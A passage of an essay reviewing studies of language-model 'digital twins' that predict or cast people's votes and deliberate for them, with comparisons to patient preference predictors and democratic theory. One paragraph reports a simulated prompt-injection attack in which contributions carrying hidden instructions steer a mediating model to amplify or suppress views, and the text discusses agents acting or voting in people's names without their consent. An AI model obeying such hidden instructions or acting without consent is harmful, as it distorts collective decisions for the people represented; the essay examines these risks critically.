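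### More data and more training

Richer descriptions of a person improve predictions a little. In the 19 studies, twins given no personal information explained 0.1% of the variance in deviations, those given demographics explained 2.2%, and those given the full record explained 4.4%. Replacing GPT-4.1 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve these results.

The records contained more information than the language models extracted. Ahn and colleagues tried ridge regression, a standard statistical method that gives each recorded fact a weight and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns. It explained 9.0% of the variance in the 19 studies and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500. That is two to three times as much as the twins did, but even 15.4% is only a quarter of the stable variance. The method also learned its weights from other participants' answers to the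 target question, so to use it for a vote, a city would have to survey some residents about each bill and extrapolate to the rest.

Fine-tuning reduced recovery of the question-specific part in both comparisons that Ahn and colleagues could make, from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the variance in the 19 studies and from 5.7 to 0.5 in Twin-2K-500. In the 19 studies, it also increased the spread of the twins' answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread. A city looking at the fine-tuned twins' votes would see a realistic range of opinions, but many would be attributed to the wrong residents.

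Park and colleagues got a better result from fine-tuning, which raised the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 69.0% to 75.2%. But they trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions it was tested on. The social science experiments in the table suggest that the gain may be smaller on new questions. One model fine-tuned on 170 experiments explained 7.6% of the variance in deviations within those experiments but only 0.7% in 40 new ones.

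### How the errors lean

Peng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method, but the two studies are not independent because Peng's data is one of the four datasets above. For each of 164 outcomes, they measured whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for twins given only demographics. The two kinds of twins were almost equally accurate, at 74.8% and 74.6%.

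Both findings can be true. Suppose two people with similar demographics answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Demographic twins predict 3 for both, and richer twins predict 3 and 5. The richer twins rank the two people correctly, but each prediction is still off by one point. A vote depends on whether someone falls above or below a threshold, so ranking people correctly is not enough to predict how they would vote.

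The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented, and closer still to the answers of demographic twins. Peng and colleagues call these problems insufficient individuation and stereotyping. The other three distortions they identify are uneven accuracy across groups, ideological bias and excessive rationality.

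The ideological bias matters for voting because, if thousands of twins share it, their errors do not cancel out. The twins were more willing than their owners to pay taxes for better healthcare for all, more favourable to regulating fees and surcharges, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring. Park and colleagues, using other questions and a newer model, found almost no lean towards either liberal or conservative answers, but their twins' attitudes followed ideology too closely. The average correlation between an attitude and ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 among demographic twins and 0.38 among twins with both interviews and surveys. Twins like these would partly restore the party bundles that augmented democracy is meant to undo.

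The twins' excessive rationality has proved harder to reduce. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested twins for omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm from inaction to a smaller harm from action. About 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine in this test, but the twins refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time, depending on the model. Someone might welcome a twin that reasons better than she does, but its vote would not be a prediction of hers.

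In Park and colleagues' economic games, twins built from interviews and surveys did no better than predicting the average choice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was 0.29, and the error from predicting the average choice was 0.28. So what people said about themselves helped to predict their other statements, but not their choices in the games.

### Panels, personality and changes of mind

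Two studies in 2026 used long-running household surveys, which contain years of answers from the same people. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave models the backgrounds of Dutch respondents and their answers from before 2023, then tested the models on later answers. On the survey's core questions, a model with no personal information matched 48% of answers. The best models with personal information, which also looked up related past answers, matched 54%. They reproduced the overall distribution of answers much better than the model without personal information, but could not identify which respondents resembled one another.

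*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports much better results from a German panel. The best twins reached 78.8% accuracy and a correlation across people of 0.59, about three times the correlation Peng and colleagues found. More personal data helped, with diminishing returns, and raw past answers gave higher accuracy than a written summary of the person. The German panel covers matters such as work, family and household equipment, where one answer can often be inferred from another. That probably explains part of the difference, since the 19 studies deliberately asked about new topics.

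Predictions of personality also depend on relevant data. In Zhang and Ma's study, the answers most closely related to personality predicted it nearly as well as the full record. Park and colleagues' twins, built from interviews and surveys, achieved a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual traits, against 0.73 for demographic twins. Social media posts were much less useful. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues had models complete a personality questionnaire from a user's Facebook posts. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and adding more text did not reliably reduce the errors. The study used older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so newer ones may do better. Still, social media posts are the type of passive data that Hidalgo's design would collect.

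A twin that represents someone over months also has to change its answers when she would. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment in which people rated a political statement, saw other people's ratings and could then revise their own. They used 12 models to build twins of 341 participants. Among the people, the correlation between how far their rating was from the others' average and how much they changed it was about 0.32. The twins mostly conformed more than the people they represented, with a higher correlation for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight. These twins were based only on demographics and personality scores, so twins based on more information might conform less.

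Zhang and Ma gave digital twins the date and an account of current events during the Covid-19 pandemic, but this barely changed how accurately most of them predicted people's answers.

### What defenders can reply

Defenders can fairly say that many of these tests used the wrong data, since few designers would base a political twin on personality tests and pricing exercises. On the ten Twin-2K-500 questions about people's own support for policies, the twins recovered 13.4 percentage points of the variance in deviations, roughly a quarter of the question-specific part. On 29 questions about other matters, they recovered 0.4 points, although people's answers were about equally stable. A twin built with Ana's views on transport and housing might do better still.

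Peng and colleagues, by contrast, found lower correlations on political outcomes than on others. The two results may concern different things. For example, one of the 19 studies covered attitudes to people who donate to both parties, which are quite different from support for or opposition to a policy.

The best evidence for twins comes from the rerun by Park and colleagues. Twins given both interviews and surveys matched 72.8% of people's answers, two-thirds of the way from guessing the most common answer (59.3%) to people's own consistency (79.5%). They agreed less often (64%) with a model that had no personal information, which reverses the pattern that Peng and colleagues found. The newer model cannot fully explain these results, because the same model given only demographics barely beat guessing the most common answer.

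An interview doesn't have to last two hours to be useful. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A 24-minute interview would cover fewer topics than excerpts scattered across a two-hour one, so it might not work quite as well.

These results come from standard survey questions, many of them close to information the twins already had. The researchers estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten, and enough information to infer the answer to about another four in ten. The twins would have less to work from when predicting a person's view of a bill on an unfamiliar subject.

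Defenders can also use twins only to estimate group averages. A twin can then be wrong about Ana, as long as the twins' errors cancel out. In the 19 studies, the twins' averages differed from people's averages by 8.6 points out of 100, enough to reverse many close votes. Peng and colleagues calculate that an average from their twins was about as reliable as one from ten randomly chosen people. The same calculation gives about 40 people for Park and colleagues' best prompted twins. A random survey of 400 residents would be far more reliable than either, though it would cost more to repeat for every bill. A sensible compromise is to survey a small sample and use it to correct the twins' averages, and Ahn and colleagues cite recent work that does this.

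### Whose answers twins get wrong

In the data of Peng and colleagues, twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, and more accurate for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Better data seems to narrow some of these gaps. When Park and colleagues built twins from interviews and surveys, accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points between educational groups and 2.6 between income groups, compared with 6.9 and 3.7 for demographic twins. The consistency of people's own answers differed slightly more between these groups. The gap between political groups was 5.2 points, the same as the gap in their consistency. Only the gap by religious attendance was larger than with demographic twins, at 3.9 points rather than 2.7. Differences between men and women were negligible.

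Jia and colleagues likewise found no large differences by gender, age or household stage. Their twins failed mainly on people with rare patterns of answers and on questions that divided respondents. Similarly, Di Cursi and colleagues found that personality predictions were better for people near the middle of a trait than for those at the extremes. One would expect this from twins whose answers stay too close to the average.

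A city that compared accuracy by age and sex could therefore find nothing wrong even if its twins misrepresented most dissenters. To detect the problem, it would have to ask a sample of residents how they would vote on each proposal, then check the twins' accuracy separately for supporters and opponents.

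## Trials of models that vote or deliberate for citizens

Survey questions only approximate the decisions a delegate would make. A few researchers have come closer to the real task by having models choose between policies or put forward a position in a person's place. None of these trials gave a model a binding vote.

### Policy choices in Brazil

During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, the website Brazucracia invited volunteers to help put together a government programme. It showed them pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on the left and Jair Bolsonaro on the right, and they picked the one they preferred. For example, they might choose between investment in clean energy, which both candidates promised, and a stronger subsidised pharmacy scheme, which only Lula promised. The volunteers could also state their age, sex, education,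 location and political leaning.

Hidalgo, Jairo Gudiño and Umberto Grandi used this data to test the idea of augmented democracy in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*. The data contains 8,719 choices by 267 people among 67 proposals, or about 33 choices each. They fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants and had the models predict the choices of the other half. The best model, LLaMA-2, got 76.7% right, and three others scored between 69% and 71%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

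The models were given only a demographic description of each person and none of her choices, so they weren't digital twins in the full sense. Two left-leaning women of the same age, education and city would get identical predictions. The result shows how well a person's demographic group predicts her choices, and a twin also given her past choices might do better.

The score may also depend heavily on how popular each proposal was, much as scores for predicting survey answers can depend on each question's average answer. The people in the training half had chosen among the same 67 proposals, so the natural benchmark would be a rule that always picks the more popular one.

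The researchers used a different benchmark, which they call the bundle rule and which assumes that left-leaning people always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat it in 21 of 24 comparisons, which covered six models, participants from both sides and proposals from both programmes. For left-leaning participants choosing Lula's proposals, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time. The models also correctly predicted between 65% and 77% of choices between two proposals from the same programme, where the bundle rule gives no answer.

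This result supports one of the motives for augmented democracy, since people's choices evidently don't just follow the programme of their own side. It is weaker evidence that the models captured individuals' preferences, because a proposal that is popular across party lines would produce the same pattern. The models did not beat the bundle rule in three comparisons, all of which involved left-leaning participants choosing Bolsonaro's proposals. A system that unbundles party programmes most needs to predict such cross-party choices correctly.

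All six models predicted left-leaning participants better than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education better than people without one. The gap remained when the researchers retrained the models on equal numbers from each group, so the left-leaning majority among the volunteers doesn't explain it. Some models also changed their answers when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals, with consistency below 70% in some cases. Before fine-tuning, the models always chose whichever proposal came first.

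The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and Gudiño-Rosero's thesis reprints the test with the same models. Newer models may do better. Hidalgo and his co-authors concluded in 2024 that language models were not ready for use in a full system of augmented democracy.

### Adding up the predictions

In the Brazilian test, the researchers also examined whether the models could help estimate what the whole group wanted. They calculated a win rate for each proposal, the share of its pairings that it won. They measured how closely the win rates from a small sample matched those from all 267 people, on a scale where 100% means the two sets rise and fall together perfectly.

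A random 5% sample contains about 13 people, and each proposal appears in only about 13 of their pairings, so its win rate depends heavily on luck. The sample alone gave a fit of about 30%. When the researchers trained a model on those 13 people and added its predictions for about 50 others, the fit rose to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. The choice of demographic facts in the prompt made little difference, which suggests that the models were mostly reproducing each proposal's general popularity. When the researchers instead gave one model some of each person's own choices and had it predict the rest, the estimate of the group's ranking improved even more.

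The method could help a city that has heard from only a handful of residents and can't afford to ask more. However, the target in this test was a group of volunteers, not the Brazilian electorate. With a fit of 75%, the method could also easily rank two proposals with similar support in the wrong order.

As the example of the 1,000 residents showed, errors can reverse a result if they fall mostly on one side. To put this in general terms, let s be the share of residents who support a proposal, a the share of supporters whose twins vote correctly, and b the same share for opponents. Then

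predicted support = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − b)

Suppose 52% support a proposal and the twins are right about 75% of the people on each side. Predicted support is 0.52 × 0.75 + 0.48 × 0.25 = 51%, so the proposal still passes. If the twins are right about 70% of supporters and 80% of opponents, predicted support is 0.52 × 0.70 + 0.48 × 0.20 = 46%, and the proposal fails. Overall accuracy is nearly the same, at 75% and 74.8%.

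The accuracy gaps in the Brazilian test could cause this. If a proposal's supporters are mostly conservatives without a degree and its opponents are mostly left-leaning graduates, the twins will wrongly count more supporters as opponents than opponents as supporters.

Even when accuracy is equal on both sides, errors pull the result towards a tie. At 75% accuracy, 52% support becomes 51% on average. This can change the outcome in small groups. If 520 of 1,000 residents are in favour and the twins' errors are independent, the proposal would lose about 22% of the time. Among 100,000 residents with the same level of support, it would practically never lose.

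That reassurance depends on the errors being independent. Suppose each twin predicts its owner's support for a proposal on a scale from 0 to 100 and is typically off by 20 points. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two twins and n is the number of twins, then

typical error of the average = 20 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the twins' errors are independent (ρ = 0), the average of 100,000 twins is typically off by only 0.06 points. If the errors have a correlation of just 0.1, it is typically off by 6.3 points. At that correlation, the average of 100 twins would be off by 6.6 points, so adding 99,900 more would bring almost no benefit. Adding twins shrinks the independent part of the average's error but not the shared part.

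Twins can share errors for several reasons. For example, if they all run on one language model and a bill's flattering title misleads it, every twin leans the same way. Hidalgo's marketplace, where users choose among competing algorithms, would help only if different models made different mistakes. Six models that were each right 70% of the time and erred independently would be right about 84% of the time by majority vote, with a coin toss to break ties. In the Brazilian test, the majority vote of the six models did no better than single models. This suggests the models tended to be wrong about the same choices, so competition between providers may be a weaker safeguard than it appears.

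A city that knew both accuracy rates could correct the total. In the example where support appears to be 46%, it would subtract 0.20, the share of opponents counted as supporters, and divide by a + b − 1, which gives (0.46 − 0.20)/0.50 = 52%. But the rates will differ from one proposal to the next, so the city would need a new sample survey for each.

### The same outcome

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) propose that a good representative is one that leads to the same collective outcome as the person herself would have. By this standard, a representative may not need to copy her. They think close imitation is partly unnecessary, because a representative can make her points in different words and serve her just as well. It may also not be enough, because a small departure early in a discussion with several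 rounds can change what everyone responds to later.

Their formal measure compares how much each participant can expect to benefit when people act for themselves and when representatives act for them. The representatives' score is the largest gap between the two across a class of decision procedures.

Jarrett and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, tested whether language models could stand in for people in group deliberation, using records of 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people in Britain. In groups of three to five, people wrote their opinions on a political question, such as whether to introduce a universal basic income. A language model acting as mediator drafted a consensus statement, each person wrote a critique of it, and the mediator revised it. The researchers fine-tuned models to write the critiques, given the question, the draft and the person's own opinion. They then gave the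 mediator these critiques in place of human ones and compared the resulting statements with those revised in the original discussions. The test used people and questions that had not appeared in training.

One participant accepted a mandatory wealth tax but worried that wealthy people would leave if it was too severe. The larger fine-tuned model wrote a critique that made the same point, while the smaller one just approved of the draft. When fine-tuned models replaced one person or the whole group, participants' estimated agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all, but models without fine-tuning lowered it significantly.

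These are estimates, because another model predicted how much each person would agree with a statement and nobody checked with the participants. The representatives also had an easier task than a twin would have, since each worked from an opinion that the person it represented had just written on the same question. Jarrett and colleagues intend such models for simulating decision procedures before people use them, and explicitly don't advocate replacing accountable humans with the models.

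When the researchers replaced only one person's critique, a language model's judgments of the final statements differed little between good and bad substitutes. Jarrett and colleagues suspect that the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques. An awkward consequence of their criterion is that if a procedure ignores someone, any representative of hers passes, because the outcome is the same. In referendums with 100,000 voters, Ana's twin could pass while voting at random for years, because its vote might never change a result.

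A designer can make the test stricter by replacing everyone at once, or by including procedures in which one participant can decide the outcome. But the more procedures the test includes, the closer it comes to requiring a copy of the person. The criterion seems suited to judging a whole system, but much less suited to judging whether Ana's own twin represents her.

A mediating model is also open to attack because, unlike a person counting ballots, it may follow instructions hidden in the text it reads. Gudiño-Rosero simulated contributions containing such instructions, for example to amplify one view or suppress another. The effectiveness of these attacks varied with the balance of opinion in the group and the rhetorical strategy.

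### Agents that deliberate alone

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built Habermolt, a public platform where AI agents deliberate for people, during a research fellowship in 2026. They had in mind decisions that affect people who are absent when the decision is made, such as a tenants' committee's vote on a rent increase.

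Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on what it learns. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it rates its notes as sufficient. The user need not know about most of the deliberations it joins. In each one, the agent writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the statements other agents have proposed and may add one of its own. A voting rule then compares the statements in pairs to choose a winner. When a new statement arrives, the site places it in the middle of every earlier agent's ranking until that agent updates the ranking.

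By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. *Habermolt* measures how similar in meaning opinions within the same deliberation are, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average similarity was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote without involving their users, and 0.649 for those written after the agent had interviewed its user about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written without the user began with the same four words.

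Some users ran their own agents outside the platform, presumably on a wider range of language models, and those agents' opinions were just as similar to one another (0.747). Like the failed majority vote in Brazil, this suggests that different models share tendencies. Opinions from agents with longer notes were no more distinct and, if anything, were slightly more similar to the others.

The agents may still have represented their users accurately, if those users held similar views and would only have worded them differently. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people who take part in one may have stronger or more unusual opinions. But the pattern fits the survey tests, in which twins' answers stayed too close to the average. A topic interview may well fix this, though it would take up some of users' time.

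Low, Duys and their co-authors compared ten ways of producing a consensus statement, including the website's own. They tested them in ten deliberations, with two language models as judges. The judges found the website's statements the most representative of the agents' profiles and opinions, but gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being concrete enough to act on, where 2 means a direction without specifics. A single language model that read all the opinions and was prompted to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but one of the judges found its statements much less representative. Naming a deadline or a responsible office means taking a position that some participants will reject. A city council that asked such a system for guidance might therefore get a statement that nobody objects to but that decides very little.

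### Whether people correct their agents

Hidalgo's design and Habermolt both depend on users to notice mistakes. On Habermolt, users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written. A weekly email shows each user one recent action by the agent, usually the one a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. Yet only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent had ever revised one.

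The other 83 may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. Given the results of the choice-blindness experiments, it would be a mistake to treat their silence as approval.

When a user corrects an opinion, the agent also usually updates its notes for future writing but leaves its earlier contributions to similar deliberations unchanged. If an agent has taken part in 30 housing debates on the mistaken assumption that Dina opposes new flats, she has to find and fix each contribution herself, and a more active agent makes more work for her. The site also can't tell whether a user is correcting an error or has changed her mind. It could ask her, and the answer matters because an error means that the old contributions were always wrong.

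Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people in Britain to build agents that would represent them on household energy. Each person filled in a survey about their values, personality and home, and GPT-5 turned the answers into a written description. In an interview of about an hour, the participants corrected the description, compared their agent's answers with their own in three situations, and had the description revised where the answers differed too much. Later, the participants and their agents separately answered questions about new situations.

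Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. On the new questions, agreement between agents and participants about whether to support or oppose each proposal ranged from complete to almost none. The agents did well mainly on questions where most people gave the same answer. Some participants chose "neither" for a proposal, but no agent did.

The errors also tended to go in one direction. One proposal was to charge electric cars more slowly when there is little renewable power. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the person was against. The interviews had not covered car charging. The people worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents wrote about the benefits to the electricity grid. A bias like this adds up across a population, and people who see only their own agent cannot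 spot it.

Fell thinks that helping to build the agents may have led people to trust them too much. By the end of the interview, most participants had seen their agent answer well, because any bad answer led to another revision. People also tend to value what they have helped to make, and to recognise themselves in flattering general descriptions. Participants' views sometimes moved towards the agent's. One participant liked a rule that would push poorer households to use power at certain times, since it might stop people watching television all day. The agent's answer focused on how hard this could be for those households, and the participant then praised it for capturing everything they would want.

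The study had 12 participants and no comparison group that received ready-made agents, so it can't establish that taking part caused the trust. The participants also hadn't seen the agents' answers to the new questions, so their confidence was reasonable given what they knew. Those questions are an imperfect test of the agents, because people rarely have settled views on car charging and might have answered differently a week later. Still, the result suggests that people's trust in their digital twins isn't enough to show that the twins represent them accurately. If most residents told a city that they felt well represented by their twins, the city would still have to check the twins' votes against the residents' own.

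Participants initially wanted an agent that advised them and acted only with permission, which would give them a chance to catch errors. But several liked the idea of an agent because they didn't want to deal with energy tariffs, so they might approve its suggestions without much thought.

### Shareholders as a test case

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) suggests trying such agents on company votes first. Many people own shares through mutual funds, whose managers vote on their behalf without knowing much about what each investor wants. Some large funds now let investors choose from a short menu of voting policies, such as one that favours environmental proposals. In a pilot by Vanguard, one of the largest fund companies, only 2% of eligible investors took up the offer.

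Under the proposal, an AI representative would learn an investor's views from questionnaires and open-ended answers, then estimate the probability that she would support each resolution. The fund would add up these probabilities, weighted by the amount each person has invested:

predicted support = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + …

Here v₁ is the first investor's share of the fund, p₁ is the probability that she would vote yes, and so on for the others. Representatives would explain their votes, and investors could correct them.

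Fulay and colleagues leave open whether to round each probability to a yes or no before adding them up, a choice that can decide the vote. Suppose investors who together own 60% of a fund each have a 55% chance of supporting a resolution, and the rest each have a 10% chance. Without rounding, predicted support is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 37%. With rounding, everyone in the larger group counts as a yes and everyone else as a no, so predicted support is 60%. If the probabilities are right, the fund should expect 37% support in a real vote. Rounding gives each investor a definite vote, as a ballot would, but here it predicts a majority that probably doesn't exist.

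One advantage of company votes as a trial is that managers already vote for these investors, so a representative has to improve only on a manager who knows little about them. Researchers could also collect investors' own votes on existing resolutions and compare them with the predictions. The proposal lists several risks: predictions may be less accurate for some groups than for others, investors may pay even less attention once an agent votes for them, and it is unclear who would be accountable for a vote that misrepresents someone. Weighting votes by money is another difficulty, because errors about a few very large investors are less likely to cancel out.

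Fulay and colleagues have not run a trial. A trial with volunteers would mostly test how well the representatives serve the small minority of investors who already take an interest in voting. To learn how well they serve other investors, a fund would probably have to pay a random sample of its investors to study some resolutions and vote.

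## Whether an accurate prediction gives a right to decide

Suppose that digital twins become perfect at predicting how people would vote. The city holds a referendum on the bus lane, and Ana plans to vote after work. At noon, a model casts her ballot without her permission, voting yes as she would have. It also votes for everyone else who was going to vote, each time as that person would have, so the result of the referendum is unchanged.

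The fifth premise in the case for delegation is that a correct prediction entitles a system to decide. In Ana's case the prediction is correct, but consent, control and accountability are missing. She never agreed to let the model vote for her, and she couldn't have stopped it or changed its vote. Nobody has to explain the vote to her or would lose anything if it had been wrong.

In elections, consent and control matter more than accuracy. If Ana misreads the ballot paper and ticks the wrong box, her vote still counts. In Britain she can appoint a friend as her proxy, and his vote counts even if he ignores her instructions. But a stranger who steals her ballot paper commits fraud even if he votes as she wanted.

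A defender of the premise can reply that we ban forgery because forgers usually get the vote wrong and nobody can tell which ones get it right. Our discomfort with the perfect model might then just be a habit we formed with imperfect ones. Perfect accuracy would remove some of the discomfort, but whoever runs the model could still decide how Ana votes, even if they always decided as she would. The philosopher Philip Pettit compares this dependence to life under a kindly master, who never interferes with his slave but could. The residents could also no longer tell if the model went wrong, since the only way to check predictions about people's votes is to ask them.

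Doctors and medical ethicists have thought longest about acting on a prediction of what someone would choose, because many of their patients cannot answer.

### Deciding for patients who cannot answer

When an unconscious patient has left no instructions, a relative usually has to decide. In many countries the relative should follow *substituted judgement*, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that the same decision is the right one. Better data can help answer only the factual question.

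Relatives are not very good at predicting which treatments a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as ventilation in imagined situations, and surrogates guessed their answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than the legal next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help. Other evidence on discussion is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists studies with a median agreement of 71%, including one in which prior discussion was associated with much higher accuracy.

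Even these figures overstate how well relatives predict patients' choices. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment after a stroke. The surrogates were right 96% of the time, but 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" for everyone would have been more accurate. The study reports kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Both groups said yes 97.5% of the time, so they would have agreed about 95.1% of the time by chance, and kappa is (96 − 95.1)/(100 − 95.1), or about 0.18.

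Shalowitz and colleagues compared relatives' predictions with those of a rule that uses no information about the individual patient. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the relatives in 78.4%, on scenarios that were probably easier than average.

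In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined *patient preference predictor*, which would use a large population survey about treatments to predict a patient's wishes from those of people with a similar age, religion, education and so on. They suggested that it could inform the discussion, set a weak default that stands unless the surrogate objects, or set a strong default that only a compelling reason can override.

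*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own emails, medical records and questionnaire answers. It describes S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A population model might predict that she would refuse tube feeding, because most young women like her would, while a personalised model might predict from her own writing that she would want it.

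In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) report that another team's prototype reached an accuracy of up to 70.6%, about as good as relatives. They also suggest that a model based on long interviews might reach about 85%. That figure comes from the first version of the study by Park and colleagues, where it was a ratio rather than a raw accuracy. The raw accuracy in the rerun of that study was 69.4%, close to the relatives' 68%, though the questions were very different.

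### Whether the right answer is enough

Critics of these predictors argue that a decision based on a correct prediction can still fail to respect the patient. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin linked the original predictor to the legal problem of "naked statistical evidence". If 90 of 100 spectators climbed the fence without paying, a spectator picked at random probably didn't pay, yet most people would think it wrong to fine him on that basis. Similarly, the fact that 90% of people like S would refuse tube feeding is no evidence of her own reasons, and a decision based on it treats her only as a member of a group.

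Using S's own writing partly answers this objection. Earp and colleagues also suspect that the objection applies a double standard. If a daughter knows from a recent conversation that her father wouldn't want to be treated if he were in a coma, but doesn't know why, few people would think she fails to respect him by reporting it. Many patients can't explain their preferences even when doctors ask them directly.

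Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if S wrote about tube feeding, her family should read what she wrote, with its date and context, instead of a model's imitation of her. If she wrote nothing relevant, the personalised model's output would be based on patterns in its general training data but would appear to represent her views. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds the patient's own statements and presents them word for word.

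The dilemma leaves out cases in which no single statement settles the question but many small clues together make one answer more likely. Such clues were far more common than direct answers in the interviews by Park and colleagues, and a search tool would extract less information from them than a predictive model would. Still, the family could judge a few quotations from the search for themselves, which they can't do with a prediction alone.

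People may also care how others reach a decision about them. A patient might not want anyone to infer her wishes from her social media posts, even if the inference is correct. Earp and colleagues would therefore make the predictor voluntary and let people exclude sources of data. They cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their family after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, however, a common view among 26 experienced surrogates was that surrogates should decide how to use a predictor, though 21 of them supported the idea of one.

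Much of this dispute depends on what autonomy means. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes autonomy as authenticity, where decisions fit the patient's preferences, from autonomy as sovereignty, where the patient forms and expresses her own decision. A prediction can help others make decisions that fit her preferences, but neither a prediction nor a relative's guess gives her sovereignty.

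Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, set out the usual order of priority in medicine: a patient's expressed wishes, then her presumed wishes, then her best interests. Expressed wishes come first partly because they are better evidence, but that isn't the only reason. Funer and Hempeler quote Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call advance directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". By writing one, a patient makes a decision as well as giving information about herself. Even a perfect prediction of her choice would not be a decision by her, just as predicting that a man will say "I do" doesn't marry him.

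Defenders of the predictors accept this order. They argue that decades of encouragement have persuaded too few people to write directives, so doctors need another source of guidance for patients without one.

### A citizen who can answer

*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* holds that inferred preferences must not replace a patient's current account when she can take part in the decision. Under the same standard in politics, the city would have to ask Ana before consulting her twin, because she is busy but, unlike an unconscious patient, able to answer. Asking her would also show whether she has changed her mind. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably, and nobody can find out whether an unconscious patient would have been one of them.

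In English law, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets others make many decisions for an adult who lacks capacity, including decisions about medical treatment, but nobody may vote on her behalf. One possible justification is that doctors must either treat a patient or withhold treatment, whereas an election can go ahead without her vote. Another is that a wrong guess about treatment mainly affects the patient, while a wrong guess about her vote affects everyone governed by the result.

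Unlike the patient, Ana can choose which questions to answer herself, whom to trust with the rest and when to withdraw that trust. Defenders of twins can say that she has no time to answer two hundred questions, so for most of them she is in practice as absent as the patient. They are right about the number of decisions, but she keeps these choices even when she doesn't answer a question herself.

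### What a vote does besides report a preference

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) distinguishes several ideas of representation, and a twin could satisfy some without satisfying others. On one view, a representative is someone whom others have authorised to act for them. A twin that Ana switched on meets this condition, but the perfect model that voted at noon doesn't. Pitkin thought a representative must also act in people's interests, be responsive to them, and explain any decision that goes against their wishes. A twin that Ana authorised years ago and has never looked at since might meet the first condition but not these others.

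Other theorists think voting is valuable because it gives people power. Niko Kolodny, for example, argues that democracy matters because it gives people an equal opportunity to influence decisions, which is different from giving them the decisions they want. If officials replaced elections with an opinion poll that always predicted the winner, citizens would get the government they would have elected but would no longer choose it.

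The perfect model complicates this argument because Ana's opinion still affects the result. If she had turned against the lane by noon, the model would have voted no. But the people who can alter the model or switch it off have far more power over the result than she does, and equal votes are supposed to prevent that.

A third argument is that people form their political views by taking part. In *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, Eubanks (2025) reviews a book by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who suggest that AI proxies could improve direct democracy by voting on people's behalf without consulting them. She objects that this puts outputs ahead of the messy process through which people form opinions and communities hold together. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* cites Alexis de Tocqueville, who thought juries were slower than judges and more likely to misapply the law, but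 taught citizens to take responsibility for their actions.

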